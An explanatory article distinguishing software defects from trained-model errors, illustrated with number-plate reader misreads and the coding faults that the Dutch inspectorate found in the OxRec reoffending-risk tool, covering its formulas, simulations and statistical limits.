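# Software Defects and Model Errors in AI Systems Built with Machine Learning

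## What is the difference between a software defect and a model error?

A software defect, or bug, is a mistake in code or configuration that makes a program behave in a way its designers did not intend. A model error is a wrong output from a trained model whose code runs as intended. An application that uses machine learning can have both problems, as did OxRec, a tool that Dutch probation services used from 2018 until February 2026 to estimate the risk that a person would reoffend. Users usually see only the wrong answer, but engineers need to know what caused it to fix the application.

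A model, in this sense, is a formula or network whose numbers come from fitting it to data. Those numbers are its parameters. During training, a program runs the model on many examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to those answers. In symbols, a model is a function f(x; θ) of an input x and parameters θ. Given n examples x₁ … xₙ with right answers y₁ … yₙ, training searches for the θ that makes the average loss small:

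(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here L measures how far an output is from the right answer. A small average loss does not guarantee a right answer for a new x. A model error occurs when the program computes f(x; θ) correctly but the result is wrong. The program has a software defect if it computes something else, passes the model a garbled x, or mishandles the output.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a standard software engineering vocabulary, in distinguishing faults from failures. A fault is in the software, while a failure occurs when a system cannot perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. A fault can be in a program for years before an input reaches it. Usage varies widely between standards and fields, especially for "error". In ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the word covers human mistakes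 and incorrect system states, while in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) a software error is an incorrect piece of source code.

### The parts of a machine-learning application

A trained model needs a lot of ordinary software around it. A person or a sensor supplies data. Preparation code turns the data into the numbers the model takes as input, for example by converting units, filling gaps or cropping a picture. The model computes an output, often a score between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the score into an answer, so 0.93 might count as a match and 0.88 might not. More code displays the answer, and a person acts on it or ignores it.

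Training sets only the model's parameters. Programmers write the rest, including the code that trains and runs the model, and somebody chooses the threshold, usually with data at hand. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) contrasts ordinary software, which represents its logic as control flow (the written sequence of branches and loops), with neural networks, whose output depends on the weights between artificial neurons. A programmer can see that a branch is wrong by reading it, but a single weight, such as 0.137, is neither right nor wrong on its own.

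### A number-plate reader

A police number-plate reader has all of these parts. The *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025), from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), describes the sequence. A camera photographs a passing car. Software finds the plate in the picture, separates the characters from the background and recognises each one. Some systems also work out which state issued the plate. The software then checks the result against hot lists, which are databases of stolen or wanted vehicles, and sends an alert to an officer's screen if it finds a match.

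Suppose the character recogniser is a trained model, and the hot list contains a stolen car with Ohio plate B41 KTR. Two innocent drivers pass the camera on the same afternoon.

Suppose a license plate reader checks passing cars against a list of stolen vehicles. A car passes with the Ohio plate 841 KTR, but the model reads the 8 as a B. The misread plate matches a stolen car's, so the system sends an alert. This is a model error, because every line of code did what its author intended. The example is realistic. AAMVA shows a plate on which the software cannot distinguish whether the first character is a "B" or an "8", or whether the third is a "6" or a "G". Fonts also differ between states, which makes the task harder.

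The other driver has the Texas plate B41 KTR. This time the model reads the number and the state correctly. The design calls for the lookup to compare both, but the programmer wrote a query that compares only the number. Because of this software defect, the lookup finds the stolen Ohio car.

In both cases, the officer sees the same false alert for B41 KTR. According to AAMVA, an alert from a car-mounted reader typically includes an infrared image of the plate and a colour picture of the vehicle. An officer can catch the misread 8 by comparing the photographed characters with the text. The Texas car passes that check because its characters match the hot list, so the officer would have to check the state to find the mistake. AAMVA says decorative plate designs have made it hard for police to recognise the issuing state at a glance.

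The two mistakes are repaired differently. For the Texas car, a programmer adds the state to the comparison and writes a test in which two states have issued the same number. Once the test passes, the mistake is gone for every plate in the country, provided the reader identifies the state correctly. Engineers can't fix the misread 8 by correcting a line of code in this way. They can collect more photographs of 8s and Bs in poor light and retrain the model, or change the camera's illumination. They can raise the threshold below which the system discards a reading, though it will then miss some stolen cars. They can also write a rule that sends any plate with a B or an 8 to a person before an alert goes out. These measures make misreads rarer or catch some of them, but the model can still make mistakes. Retraining can also shift its mistakes to other characters, and it wouldn't help the Texas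 driver, because the comparison would still ignore the state.

Both halves of the example resemble real police stops. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes a case in Española, New Mexico. According to a lawsuit against the city, a reader misread the final "2" of a plate as a "7", and police handcuffed a 12-year-old whose older sister was driving. In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, officers stopped a family at gunpoint because their car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city paid a $1.9 million settlement in 2024. Aurora's police chief, Vanessa Wilson, told 9NEWS that the readers "just read the numbers" and do not recognise a state.

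Aurora's readers may not have had a defect. AAMVA lists determining the issuing state as an "optional" step. If the designers never meant the readers to identify a state, the code did what they intended, and the fault lay in the design or in the decision to rely on it for armed stops. Wilson's account does not settle what they intended. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a list from the Institute for Justice, a legal group that is suing over plate-reader networks, conflicts with Wilson's account because it classifies the Aurora stop as a misread. Wilson's explanation is more specific, and CBS News also describes a match with a vehicle from another state.

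Many false alerts involve neither a defect nor a model error. The Institute for Justice analysed 27 cases since 2018 and attributed about a third to machine errors. The rest came from people who entered wrong information or misunderstood the plate reader's output. The cases come from news reports and court records, so that share may not hold for false alerts in general, and the Aurora entry suggests that some of the labels are unreliable. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes a response in which the Los Angeles Police Department blamed late record updates. If a stolen car is returned to its owner but its plate stays on the hot list, the system can produce a false alert even when the code is correct and the plate is read correctly.

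Causes can also combine. The Drive's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over Stolen Plates* describes a New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, that somebody entered into the system as "34 DTM", without the small digits in the middle. Flock Safety's cameras also ignored small middle digits, so they read a different vehicle's plate, 34 10 DTM, as "34 DTM" and alerted the police. If the lookup required an exact match, either a correct entry or a correct reading would have prevented the alert.

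### Why the line can blur

We can call something a defect only if we can state what the program should have done. This is easy for the plate lookup, which should report a match if and only if the number and state both agree. It is much harder for a learned task. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a B under every font, angle and layer of dirt, and a rule for recognising a particular face is even harder to write. People usually train a model because they don't have such a rule.

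*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) treats this lack of specifications as a key difference between machine learning and traditional software engineering. An ordinary component has a specification that determines whether its output is correct for a given input, and engineers who find a wrong output say the component has a bug. They would not accept a sorting routine that sorts only 98% of lists correctly. With a learned component, people may disagree about whether a prediction is correct, and even where they agree, nobody expects the model to be right on every input. Engineers instead judge whether the model fits the problem well enough, usually by measuring its accuracy.

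Assigning blame then becomes difficult. Kästner and colleagues discuss a captioning system that described a photograph of a baby-shower cake made of diapers as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The system chained three models. One detected objects and reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. Another produced candidate sentences, including the odd phrase about a blender sitting. A third ranked the candidates and chose that sentence despite the low confidence. None of the three worked perfectly, and none had a specification that would show it was at fault. Kästner and colleagues do not regard the problem as wholly new, since software engineers have long worked with weak or wrong specifications and with components that clash in unforeseen ways. That seems right, so the boundary is sometimes uncertain in ordinary code too, as the Aurora readers show.

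A buyer can still write a partial specification by setting a performance target. Flock Safety claims, according to the Institute for Justice, that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass them. A single misread is consistent with that figure, but a camera that captured only 80 in 100 would fall short of it, even if nobody could find a faulty line of code. Such a target lets the buyer judge whether the model as a whole is good enough, but not whether any individual mistake is a defect.

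These difficulties have produced two usages of "bug". In the narrow usage, a bug is a mistake in code. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* is close to this usage. It traces machine-learning bugs to the program that builds the model, the production code that runs it and the underlying framework, and it distinguishes them from bugs elsewhere in the same product, such as a fault in how a chatbot presents its output. In the broad usage, a bug is anything that keeps a system from doing its job. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a machine-learning bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions, and it includes flaws in the data as well as in the program and the framework. By that definition, the misread 8 is a bug if, for example, the training photographs contained too few dirty plates. *The Fallacy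 of AI Functionality* (2022) similarly considers AI products that do not work, whatever the reason.

The wide usage reflects the concerns of a driver held at gunpoint. The narrow one is more useful for diagnosis because it separates problems a programmer can correct from those that need new data, a new model or a different way of using the output. The choice of word also affects who takes the blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning as readily as a bug, and that people often excuse bugs as unavoidable. The paper also describes a fault that fits neither usage well, an unsound premise. A model built to identify criminals by their physical characteristics may beat chance in a test and run on flawless code, but its conclusions would still rest on a false assumption.

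Older classifications of computer failures mostly did not separate software defects from model errors. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) reproduce a 1994 list by Peter Neumann whose ten headings range from mistakes in requirements to acts of God. Program bugs fall under one heading, and no heading covers learned components. Scott and Yampolskiy's own scheme sorts failures by consequences, human intent, preventability and stage of development. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) distinguish failures of robustness, specification and assurance. A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control a system in operation. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) group 28 factors by whether designers left something out or did something they should not have done.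 Categories like these help with other questions, but a model's misreading of a character and a faulty database query can fall into the same category.

### Malfunction and insufficiency in road vehicles

Car safety engineers have built a similar distinction into their standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it. That assumption can fail for systems that have to perceive their surroundings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) therefore published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for systems that can behave dangerously "despite these systems being free from the faults" that ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448 mentions machine learning as an area where this particularly matters.

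ISO 21448 calls the causes functional insufficiencies and divides them into two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range or an algorithm's tendency to misclassify. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the description of what the system should do, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. Either one stays harmless until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an automated emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and slows the car on a highway. The brake's perception was not accurate enough for that scene, which is not a malfunction as ISO 26262 defines the term.

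Applied by analogy to the plate reader, these terms cover the Aurora case. The query that omits the state when the design requires it is a fault of the ISO 26262 kind, and the misread 8 is a performance insufficiency. If the designers never required the reader to identify a state, it has an insufficiency of specification.

ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which matches the broad use of "bug". It treats the two separately because insufficiencies call for different measures, including tests in a wide range of traffic scenes, restrictions on where a function may operate, and monitoring after sale. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI components, extending ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies.

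## What did faulty code do to the Dutch reoffending predictions?

Dutch probation services advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service about suspects, convicted people and prisoners. They may recommend conditions such as treatment or a ban from certain places, and judges can weigh the advice when sentencing or deciding on early release. Each piece of advice includes an estimate of the person's risk of reoffending. From 2018, staff had to run OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, before settling on that estimate. In 2023 and 2024 they ran it more than 43,500 times a year.

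In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch inspectorate for justice and security, reported three mistakes in the probation services' version of OxRec. All three had been in the software since the services started using it, so it had never computed the percentages that OxRec's developers intended.

### From thirteen answers to a risk category

A probation worker enters 13 characteristics: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence was violent, any earlier conviction for violence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychological problems. The tool returns the chance of any new offence (general reoffending) and the chance of a new violent offence, each within one year and within two years.

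The calculation uses Cox regression, a statistical method for studying the time until an event, in this case a new offence. Fitting the model to records of past prisoners gives each answer a parameter, which is positive if people with that characteristic tended to reoffend sooner and negative if later. *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* (Fazel, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the original parameters, which came from Swedish data. The program adds up the parameters for all the answers to get a score. For violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the score and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

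A formula then turns the sum into a percentage. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch offenders. It predicted far more reoffending than had occurred, so they adjusted the formula to Dutch rates, with one version for people leaving prison and another for people on probation. For general reoffending within two years, the two versions are:

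Detained: risk = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × z)

Not detained: risk = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × z)

z is the sum of the parameters minus 0.0392, a constant that stands in for a characteristic the Dutch version leaves out. The chance that a detained person with z = 0 does not reoffend within two years is 0.4450, so that person's risk is 1 − 0.4450, or 55.5%. A higher z makes the exponent larger and the risk higher. A non-detained person with z = 0 has a risk of 43.9%. The percentages are lower for this group because 28% of its members reoffended within two years, compared with 44% of the prisoners.

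Suppose a detained person has z = −0.5. Multiplying by 0.8604 gives −0.430, and exp(−0.430) is 0.650. Raising 0.4450 to the power 0.650 gives 0.591, the chance of no new offence, so the risk is 40.9%.

The last step compares the two-year percentage with two thresholds. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high. A person with a 40.9% risk of general reoffending is in the medium category. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10% and 30%. The software copies the percentage and the category into the probation report, through which they reach the courtroom.

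### Three mistakes in the code

The Inspectorate examined the program code, the functional design and the version history, and found that the program had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. The program therefore predicted a lower risk of reoffending for detained people than the correct formula would have, and a higher risk for everyone else. The table shows the results of the two published formulas for a range of scores.

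| Score z | Formula for detained people | Formula for non-detained people |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 29.0% (low) | 23.4% (low) |
| −0.75 | 34.6% (medium) | 27.6% (low) |
| −0.50 | 40.9% (medium) | 32.4% (medium) |
| 0 | 55.5% (high) | 43.9% (medium) |
| 0.50 | 71.2% (high) | 57.3% (high) |

A detained person with z = 0 should have had a risk of 55.5% but came out at 43.9%, which is medium instead of high. A non-detained person with the same score came out at 55.5% and moved the other way. (The published formula for non-detained people also ignores the length of detention, so the swap may have altered z slightly as well. The table leaves this out.)

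The thresholds show who changed category. Detained people with an intended risk between 30% and about 38% were rated low instead of medium, and those between 50% and about 63% were rated medium instead of high. Non-detained people between about 24% and 30% were rated medium instead of low, and those between about 40% and 50% were rated high instead of medium. Fazel and colleagues had found that very few non-detained people should score above 50%, so the swap put some of them in the high category, which the model almost never used for their group.

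The program also classed anyone detained for less than six months as non-detained. On its own, this mistake would have given them the wrong formula. Because of the swap, however, the program used the detained formula for everyone it classed as non-detained, so people with short detentions got the right one.

This cancellation makes a partial repair dangerous. If a programmer corrects the swap but leaves the six-month rule alone, the prediction for a person with a short detention and z = 0 drops from the correct 55.5% to 43.9%. In the Dutch sample of Fazel and colleagues, 76% of the prisoners had spent less than six months in prison, so a mistake that did no harm for seven years could then affect most of the prisoners the tool assesses.

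The remaining mistake was in the drug misuse parameter for general reoffending. The published value is 0.571, but the Inspectorate found 0.512 in the program. When a worker recorded that someone misused drugs, that person's score was therefore 0.059 too low.

The effect is easiest to see in a plain Cox formula, 1 − S^exp(z), where S is the chance of no new offence at z = 0. Lowering z by 0.059 multiplies the exponent by exp(−0.059), or about 0.943. For a drug user whose correct risk is 31%, the chance of no new offence is 0.69. The wrong parameter raises that chance to 0.69^0.943, or 0.705, so the predicted risk falls to 29.5% and the person moves from medium to low risk.

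The Dutch formulas reduce the error slightly because they multiply z by 0.8604 or 0.7741. A correct 31% then becomes 29.7% for a detained person and 29.8% for a non-detained person, both still below the 30% threshold. But the wrong parameter changes the category only for drug users whose correct risk is between 30% and about 31%, or between 50% and about 52%, while the swap moved people across much wider bands.

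In practice the mistakes acted together. For a non-detained drug user with an intended risk of 43.9%, the wrong parameter lowered the figure slightly, but the swap raised it by much more, and the program returned 53.7%. For a detained drug user with an intended risk of 55.5%, both mistakes lowered the figure, and the program returned 42.4%.

All three mistakes are clearly software defects. Unlike the number-plate model, OxRec had a published formula and parameters to follow, so anyone with a calculator could have checked the program against them.

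### The Inspectorate's simulation

To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate created a dataset with every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million. It computed the risk for each combination twice, first with the published formulas and parameters and then with those in the probation services' software. It then compared the resulting risk percentages and categories.

| Outcome | Same category | Category too low | Category too high |
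|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The faulty code changed the category for general reoffending in about 21% of combinations and the category for violent reoffending in about 6%. The unrounded percentage was wrong in every combination. For general reoffending, it was too low in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and too high in the rest, by 6.2 points on average. Some errors exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, it was too low in 58% of combinations, by only 1 point on average, and too high in the rest, by 0.8 points on average.

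According to the Inspectorate, the swap caused smaller errors for violence because the two violence formulas differ less from each other. The figures in Fazel and colleagues support this explanation. At z = 0, the violence formulas give 21.9% for detained people and 18.3% for non-detained people, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 11.6 points for general reoffending.

The 21% also covers more than the code defects. In the simulated version of the services' software, the Inspectorate included the effect of two variables that the Dutch version omits, migration background and severe mental illness. Leaving them out was a modelling choice that the code implemented as intended. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, State Secretary A.C.L. Rutte attributed the 21%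 to implementation defects alone. That is too simple, although the swap probably accounts for most of the 21%, given how far it moved the percentages.

"Correct" in this comparison means only that the software agrees with the published model, which can itself be wrong about a person. Fazel and colleagues found that, among the Dutch prisoners to whom the adjusted model gave a risk above 50%, 60% reoffended within two years. The other 40% did not, although the researchers had computed their scores correctly.

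Press coverage obscured this difference. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which sounds like a rate of failed predictions. The Inspectorate's own press release, reproduced in Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, said that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. The simulation supports neither description, because it counted combinations of answers and included no actual recommendations or information about who reoffended.

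### Did the defects matter for real cases?

The developer of OxRec disputed the Inspectorate's account. NL Times (2026) quoted Seena Fazel, of the University of Oxford, as saying that the Inspectorate had "overstated the impact of the reported underestimation". Fazel's team had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%.

Both simulations need testing against the people whom probation services assess. The Inspectorate's method gives every combination of answers the same weight, but real people are not evenly spread across them. Half of the combinations are female, for example, while women made up 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the non-prisoners in the Dutch sample of Fazel and colleagues. Only 4% of the prisoners had spent two years or more in detention. Multiplying 21% by 43,500, which gives about 9,000, is therefore not a reliable estimate of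 how many people a year received the wrong category.

Equal weighting may also explain why underestimates made up 75% of the simulated errors for general reoffending. This is an inference, because the Inspectorate does not set out its grid in full. Its description of OxRec lists four lengths of detention: under 6 months, 6 to 12 months, 12 to 24 months, and 24 months or more. If the grid gave equal weight to each of these and to no detention, the swap would lower the predicted risk in three fifths of the combinations and raise it in one fifth. In the remaining fifth, the people with short detentions, the program used the right formula and only the smaller faults had any effect. If the swap also outweighed the other faults wherever it applied, underestimates would make up between 60% and 80% of the errors, which is consistent with the reported 75%.

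The Dutch sample looks very different. About 13% of people in it had spent six months or more in detention, 45% had spent less than six months, and 41% were not detained. By the same reasoning, the share of underestimates would be between 13% and 59%, so overestimates could easily have outnumbered them. The Inspectorate's summary, that a correct program would usually have given a higher category, describes the grid and may be wrong for the people who were assessed.

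The true mix since 2018 may differ again, because the sample dates from 2011 and 2012 and consists of convicted people, whereas the services also used OxRec for suspects. It is also unclear whether the share of changed categories would be above or below 21%. Short detentions were common in the sample, and the swap did no harm in those cases, but the average non-detained person had a 28% chance of reoffending, which is within the range that the swap raised from low to medium.

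The meaning of Fazel's 1% depends on which outcome the average covers and on whether errors in opposite directions cancel. For violent reoffending, the Inspectorate's simulation implies an average error of about 0.9 points when underestimates and overestimates don't cancel. If Fazel's figure refers to violence, the two sides hardly disagree about the size of the errors.

For general reoffending, the same calculation on the Inspectorate's figures gives an average error of 5.2 points. If underestimates and overestimates cancel out, the average is an underestimate of 2.1 points. The result also depends on the mix of people. In a rough calculation with the published formulas, the swap raises the prediction for a typical non-detained person from 28% to 35% and lowers it for a typical detained person from 44% to 35%. If 41% of people move up by 7 points and 13% move down by 9, the average prediction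 rises by less than 2 points, although more than half of the people have a prediction that is wrong by 7 points or more.

An average of about 1% is therefore believable, but a small average can include large errors in both directions, and probation workers saw each person's own percentage and category. Fazel has good reason to doubt that the simulation measured the real impact, since it did not use real cases. But the published formulas alone show that the swap could move a person across a threshold, and that it did so over wide ranges of risk.

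### What nobody measured

The Inspectorate did not establish which people had received a wrong category. It also did not study how OxRec's results affected probation workers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. A wrong category did not automatically lead to wrong advice, because workers also made their own assessment and could depart from the tool if they gave reasons.

The Inspectorate found references to OxRec estimates in 97 published judgments, all concerning general reoffending, the outcome with the larger errors. The real number is probably higher, because Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. A reference does not prove that the estimate changed the sentence, and nobody has recalculated the scores in those 97 cases.

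Struijs, a member of parliament, asked in a written question how many violent offenders had got out earlier because of the faulty algorithm (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). Van Bruggen, who had succeeded Rutte as state secretary, gave no number and answered that nobody can establish in retrospect whether workers would have given different advice, because the advice always rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct.

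This is a good reason for not knowing the effect on sentences, but it does not rule out a smaller investigation. OxRec's calculation involves no human judgement once the worker has entered the answers. If the services still have those answers, they could run them through a correct program and count how many people OxRec placed in too high or too low a category. They seem to have at least some of the data, since the Inspectorate suggested that they could have retrained OxRec on information collected since 2018. A recalculation would settle much of the dispute between Fazel and the Inspectorate. It could also identify the cases in which the advice matched a wrong category.

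### Repair and suspension

In July 2025 the Inspectorate told the boards of the three probation organisations about its first findings. It thought the logical course was for them to repair the defects as soon as possible, or to suspend OxRec if they could not do so quickly. The organisations replied that suspending it would seriously disrupt their work.

They repaired the swap in the autumn of 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, and kept using the tool. Rutte's letter also mentions other adjustments, without specifying whether these included the six-month rule. If they did not, people with short detentions would have started to receive percentages that were too low when the repair removed the swap error for everyone else. This possibility follows from how the two defects interacted, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

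The probation organisations suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day Rutte sent the Inspectorate's report to parliament. Struijs asked why they had not done so earlier. Struijs and Van Bruggen record the explanation that many workers used the tool every day and needed new working arrangements first. DutchNews.nl reported that Jessica Westerik, the director of the probation service, called the findings "very confrontational" in a television interview.

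During the suspension, probation workers continue to estimate the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire and their own judgement. They cannot compare the result with OxRec's, but a colleague may check it instead. The services continued to use three other risk tools, which apply only to men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate had found no coding defects in those three, but noted that the software did not compute the combined score their manuals require.

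The organisations plan to bring OxRec back. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, they will first verify the whole software implementation and investigate whether any of the variables discriminate. The *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry in the government's Algorithm Register lists the tool as "In use", but the entry was last changed on 15 December 2025, two months before the suspension. On 4 March 2026, Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in the autumn but set no date for the tool's return.

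## Why does a trained model err even when the code is correct?

Even if the probation services had programmed OxRec correctly, it would have made many wrong predictions. The Dutch validation study gives a good idea of how many, because Fazel and colleagues did their own calculations before the services began using a faulty version. The study's results therefore include model errors but were not affected by the three software defects.

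### Ranking and calibration

Researchers judge a model like OxRec on two separate qualities: how well it ranks people, and whether its percentages are right.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose two reoffenders had predicted risks of 50% and 30%, and three people who did not reoffend had 40%, 20% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender, and the reoffender has the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

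Calibration is the agreement between predicted chances and observed frequencies. If 100 people each have a predicted 20% risk of reoffending, about 20 should reoffend. If only 10 do, the model overestimates the risk for that group.

A model can have a good AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged, because everyone keeps the same place in the ranking, but the predicted risks are then far too low. Of the Dutch prisoners, 44% reoffended within two years, so a model that gave every prisoner a risk of 44% would be right on average but could not distinguish prisoners at higher risk from those at lower risk.

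OxRec ranked people by their risk of reoffending less accurately in the Netherlands than in Sweden. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* compares an AUC of 0.75 in the Swedish study with 0.68 in the Dutch one, which moves the tool from "reasonable" to "limited" on a common scale. However, the 0.75 is for violent reoffending within one year, while the 0.68 covers two years. The Swedish two-year figure was 0.76, so the drop over the same period is slightly larger. Over two years, if each pair consists of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the model put 24 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order in Sweden and 32 in the Netherlands.

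### What a correct percentage leaves open

The Inspectorate's report includes a fictional OxRec result in which a person has a 36% risk of reoffending within two years. If the model is perfectly calibrated, about 36 of every 100 people with that result will reoffend. The percentage is right for the group, but it does not show which people will reoffend. Someone who must make a yes-or-no prediction for each person from the percentage alone makes the fewest errors by predicting that none will reoffend, and is still wrong about roughly 36 of the 100.

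If people with the same answers reoffend with probability p, any rule based only on those answers will be wrong at least as often as the smaller of p and 1 − p. Lowering this minimum error rate takes more information about the people, not better code. Suppose an interviewer could divide the 100 people into 30 who are likely to reoffend, of whom 24 do, and 70 who are unlikely to, of whom 12 do. Predicting "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second gives 18 mistakes, compared with 36 from predicting "no" for everyone. Some uncertainty would remain, because a new offence can depend on events after the assessment, such as a relapse or a lost job.

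The developers deliberately kept OxRec short. In the original Swedish study, Fazel and colleagues wrote that adding risk factors from interviews and misconduct in prison might improve accuracy but would make the tool more complex and slower to use. They also acknowledged that it has "low predictive accuracy at the individual level" and concluded that it could not justify preventive detention. When they tested the model on Swedish prisoners from other areas, with a threshold of 50% for any reoffending within two years, it misclassified 2,367 of 7,987 people, or 30%.

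### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

Other errors arose from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on. This model's parameters came from data on 37,100 prisoners released in Sweden between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch services applied the model to prisoners, convicted people who were not in prison, and suspects.

The Dutch prisoners differed from the Swedish ones in ways that should have raised their risk. Fazel and colleagues found drug use in 30% of them, compared with 23% in Sweden, and an earlier conviction for violence in 67%, compared with 53%. Yet only 44% reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the Swedish prisoners. The shift therefore involved more than a different mix of people, because the same characteristics went with less reoffending in the Netherlands. As a result, the original formula overestimated the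 risk there. At a score of 0, the Swedish formula gives a 71% risk of any new offence within two years, while the adjusted Dutch formula for prisoners gives 55.5%.

A shift can also make a model underestimate risk. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people. The unadjusted model systematically underestimated their risk, although it still ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71. Determining the direction of the error required local data.

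Some loss of accuracy in a new country is normal. Fazel and colleagues point out that other tools did worse in field studies. For example, the HCR-20, a widely used violence checklist, had an AUC of 0.60 in Belgium. This supports choosing OxRec over those tools, but it does not make OxRec's predictions more accurate.

### The same question with a different meaning

A parameter only makes sense with the definition researchers used to estimate it. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch definitions differ from the original ones for 11 of the 13 characteristics. In the Swedish data, a person counted as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Dutch version, volunteering and looking after children also count.

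For example, a man might volunteer at a sports club and have no paid work. The Swedish researchers who developed the model would have counted him as unemployed, which raises the score. If a Dutch probation worker counts him as employed, he gets a lower score than the researchers would have given him. The program adds up the numbers correctly, but one of them is meant for people the researchers would have counted as employed.

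The definition of alcohol misuse changed too. The Swedish study used diagnoses from patient registers, while the Dutch validation relied on a note in the probation file that the person was "drinking a lot". Similar shares of prisoners met the two definitions, 22% and 21%, but they were not necessarily the same kind of people.

Fazel and colleagues suggest that the changed definitions may have contributed to the lower AUC, so they regard 0.68 as a possible minimum that more precise definitions could improve on. That is plausible, but the population also differed, and their study cannot separate the two effects.

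### Two missing variables

The two variables that the Dutch version omits, severe mental illness and migration background, cause errors of their own.

The researchers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so they set the variable to zero for everyone. The tool therefore treats a person with psychosis as if they did not have it, and the Inspectorate concluded that its risk estimates for such people are too low. This may apply only to violent reoffending, because the notes to the published formulas list the variable as missing from the violence formulas but not from the general ones.

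Fazel replied in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the omission is unlikely to have more than a minimal impact, since no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such an illness. He is right about the average, but 3% of 43,500 annual assessments is about 1,300, and in those cases the tool leaves out a factor its developers had found predictive. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, by Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, criticises existing risk tools for excluding important background predictors.

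The researchers left out migration background because it could lead to discrimination, and replaced it with a constant. In the Swedish data, 30.75% of prisoners had a migration background, so the Dutch formula applies 30.75% of the parameter for migration background to everyone. For general reoffending, that parameter is −0.1275, which means that Swedish prisoners with a migration background reoffended less than others with the same answers. The resulting constant is −0.0392.

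This choice was meant to protect people with a migration background from discrimination, but compared with the full model, it raises their scores by 0.0883 and lowers everyone else's by 0.0392. If the Swedish parameter also held in the Netherlands, a detained person's predicted risk of 50% would rise to 52.7% if they had a migration background and fall to 48.8% if they did not.

### Convictions instead of offences

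Researchers cannot observe every crime, so in the Swedish study, Fazel and colleagues counted a person as having reoffended if a court convicted them of a new offence. The Dutch validation also took its outcomes from official criminal registers. If a person rated low risk commits a burglary and is never caught, the prediction therefore counts as correct.

If the police catch offenders more often in poor neighbourhoods, a model trained on convictions will give the neighbourhood too much weight as a sign of offending. Validation will not reveal the mistake, because it compares the predictions with the same kind of record. A calibrated prediction of 36% is the chance of a recorded offence, and the chance of an actual offence is higher by an unknown amount.

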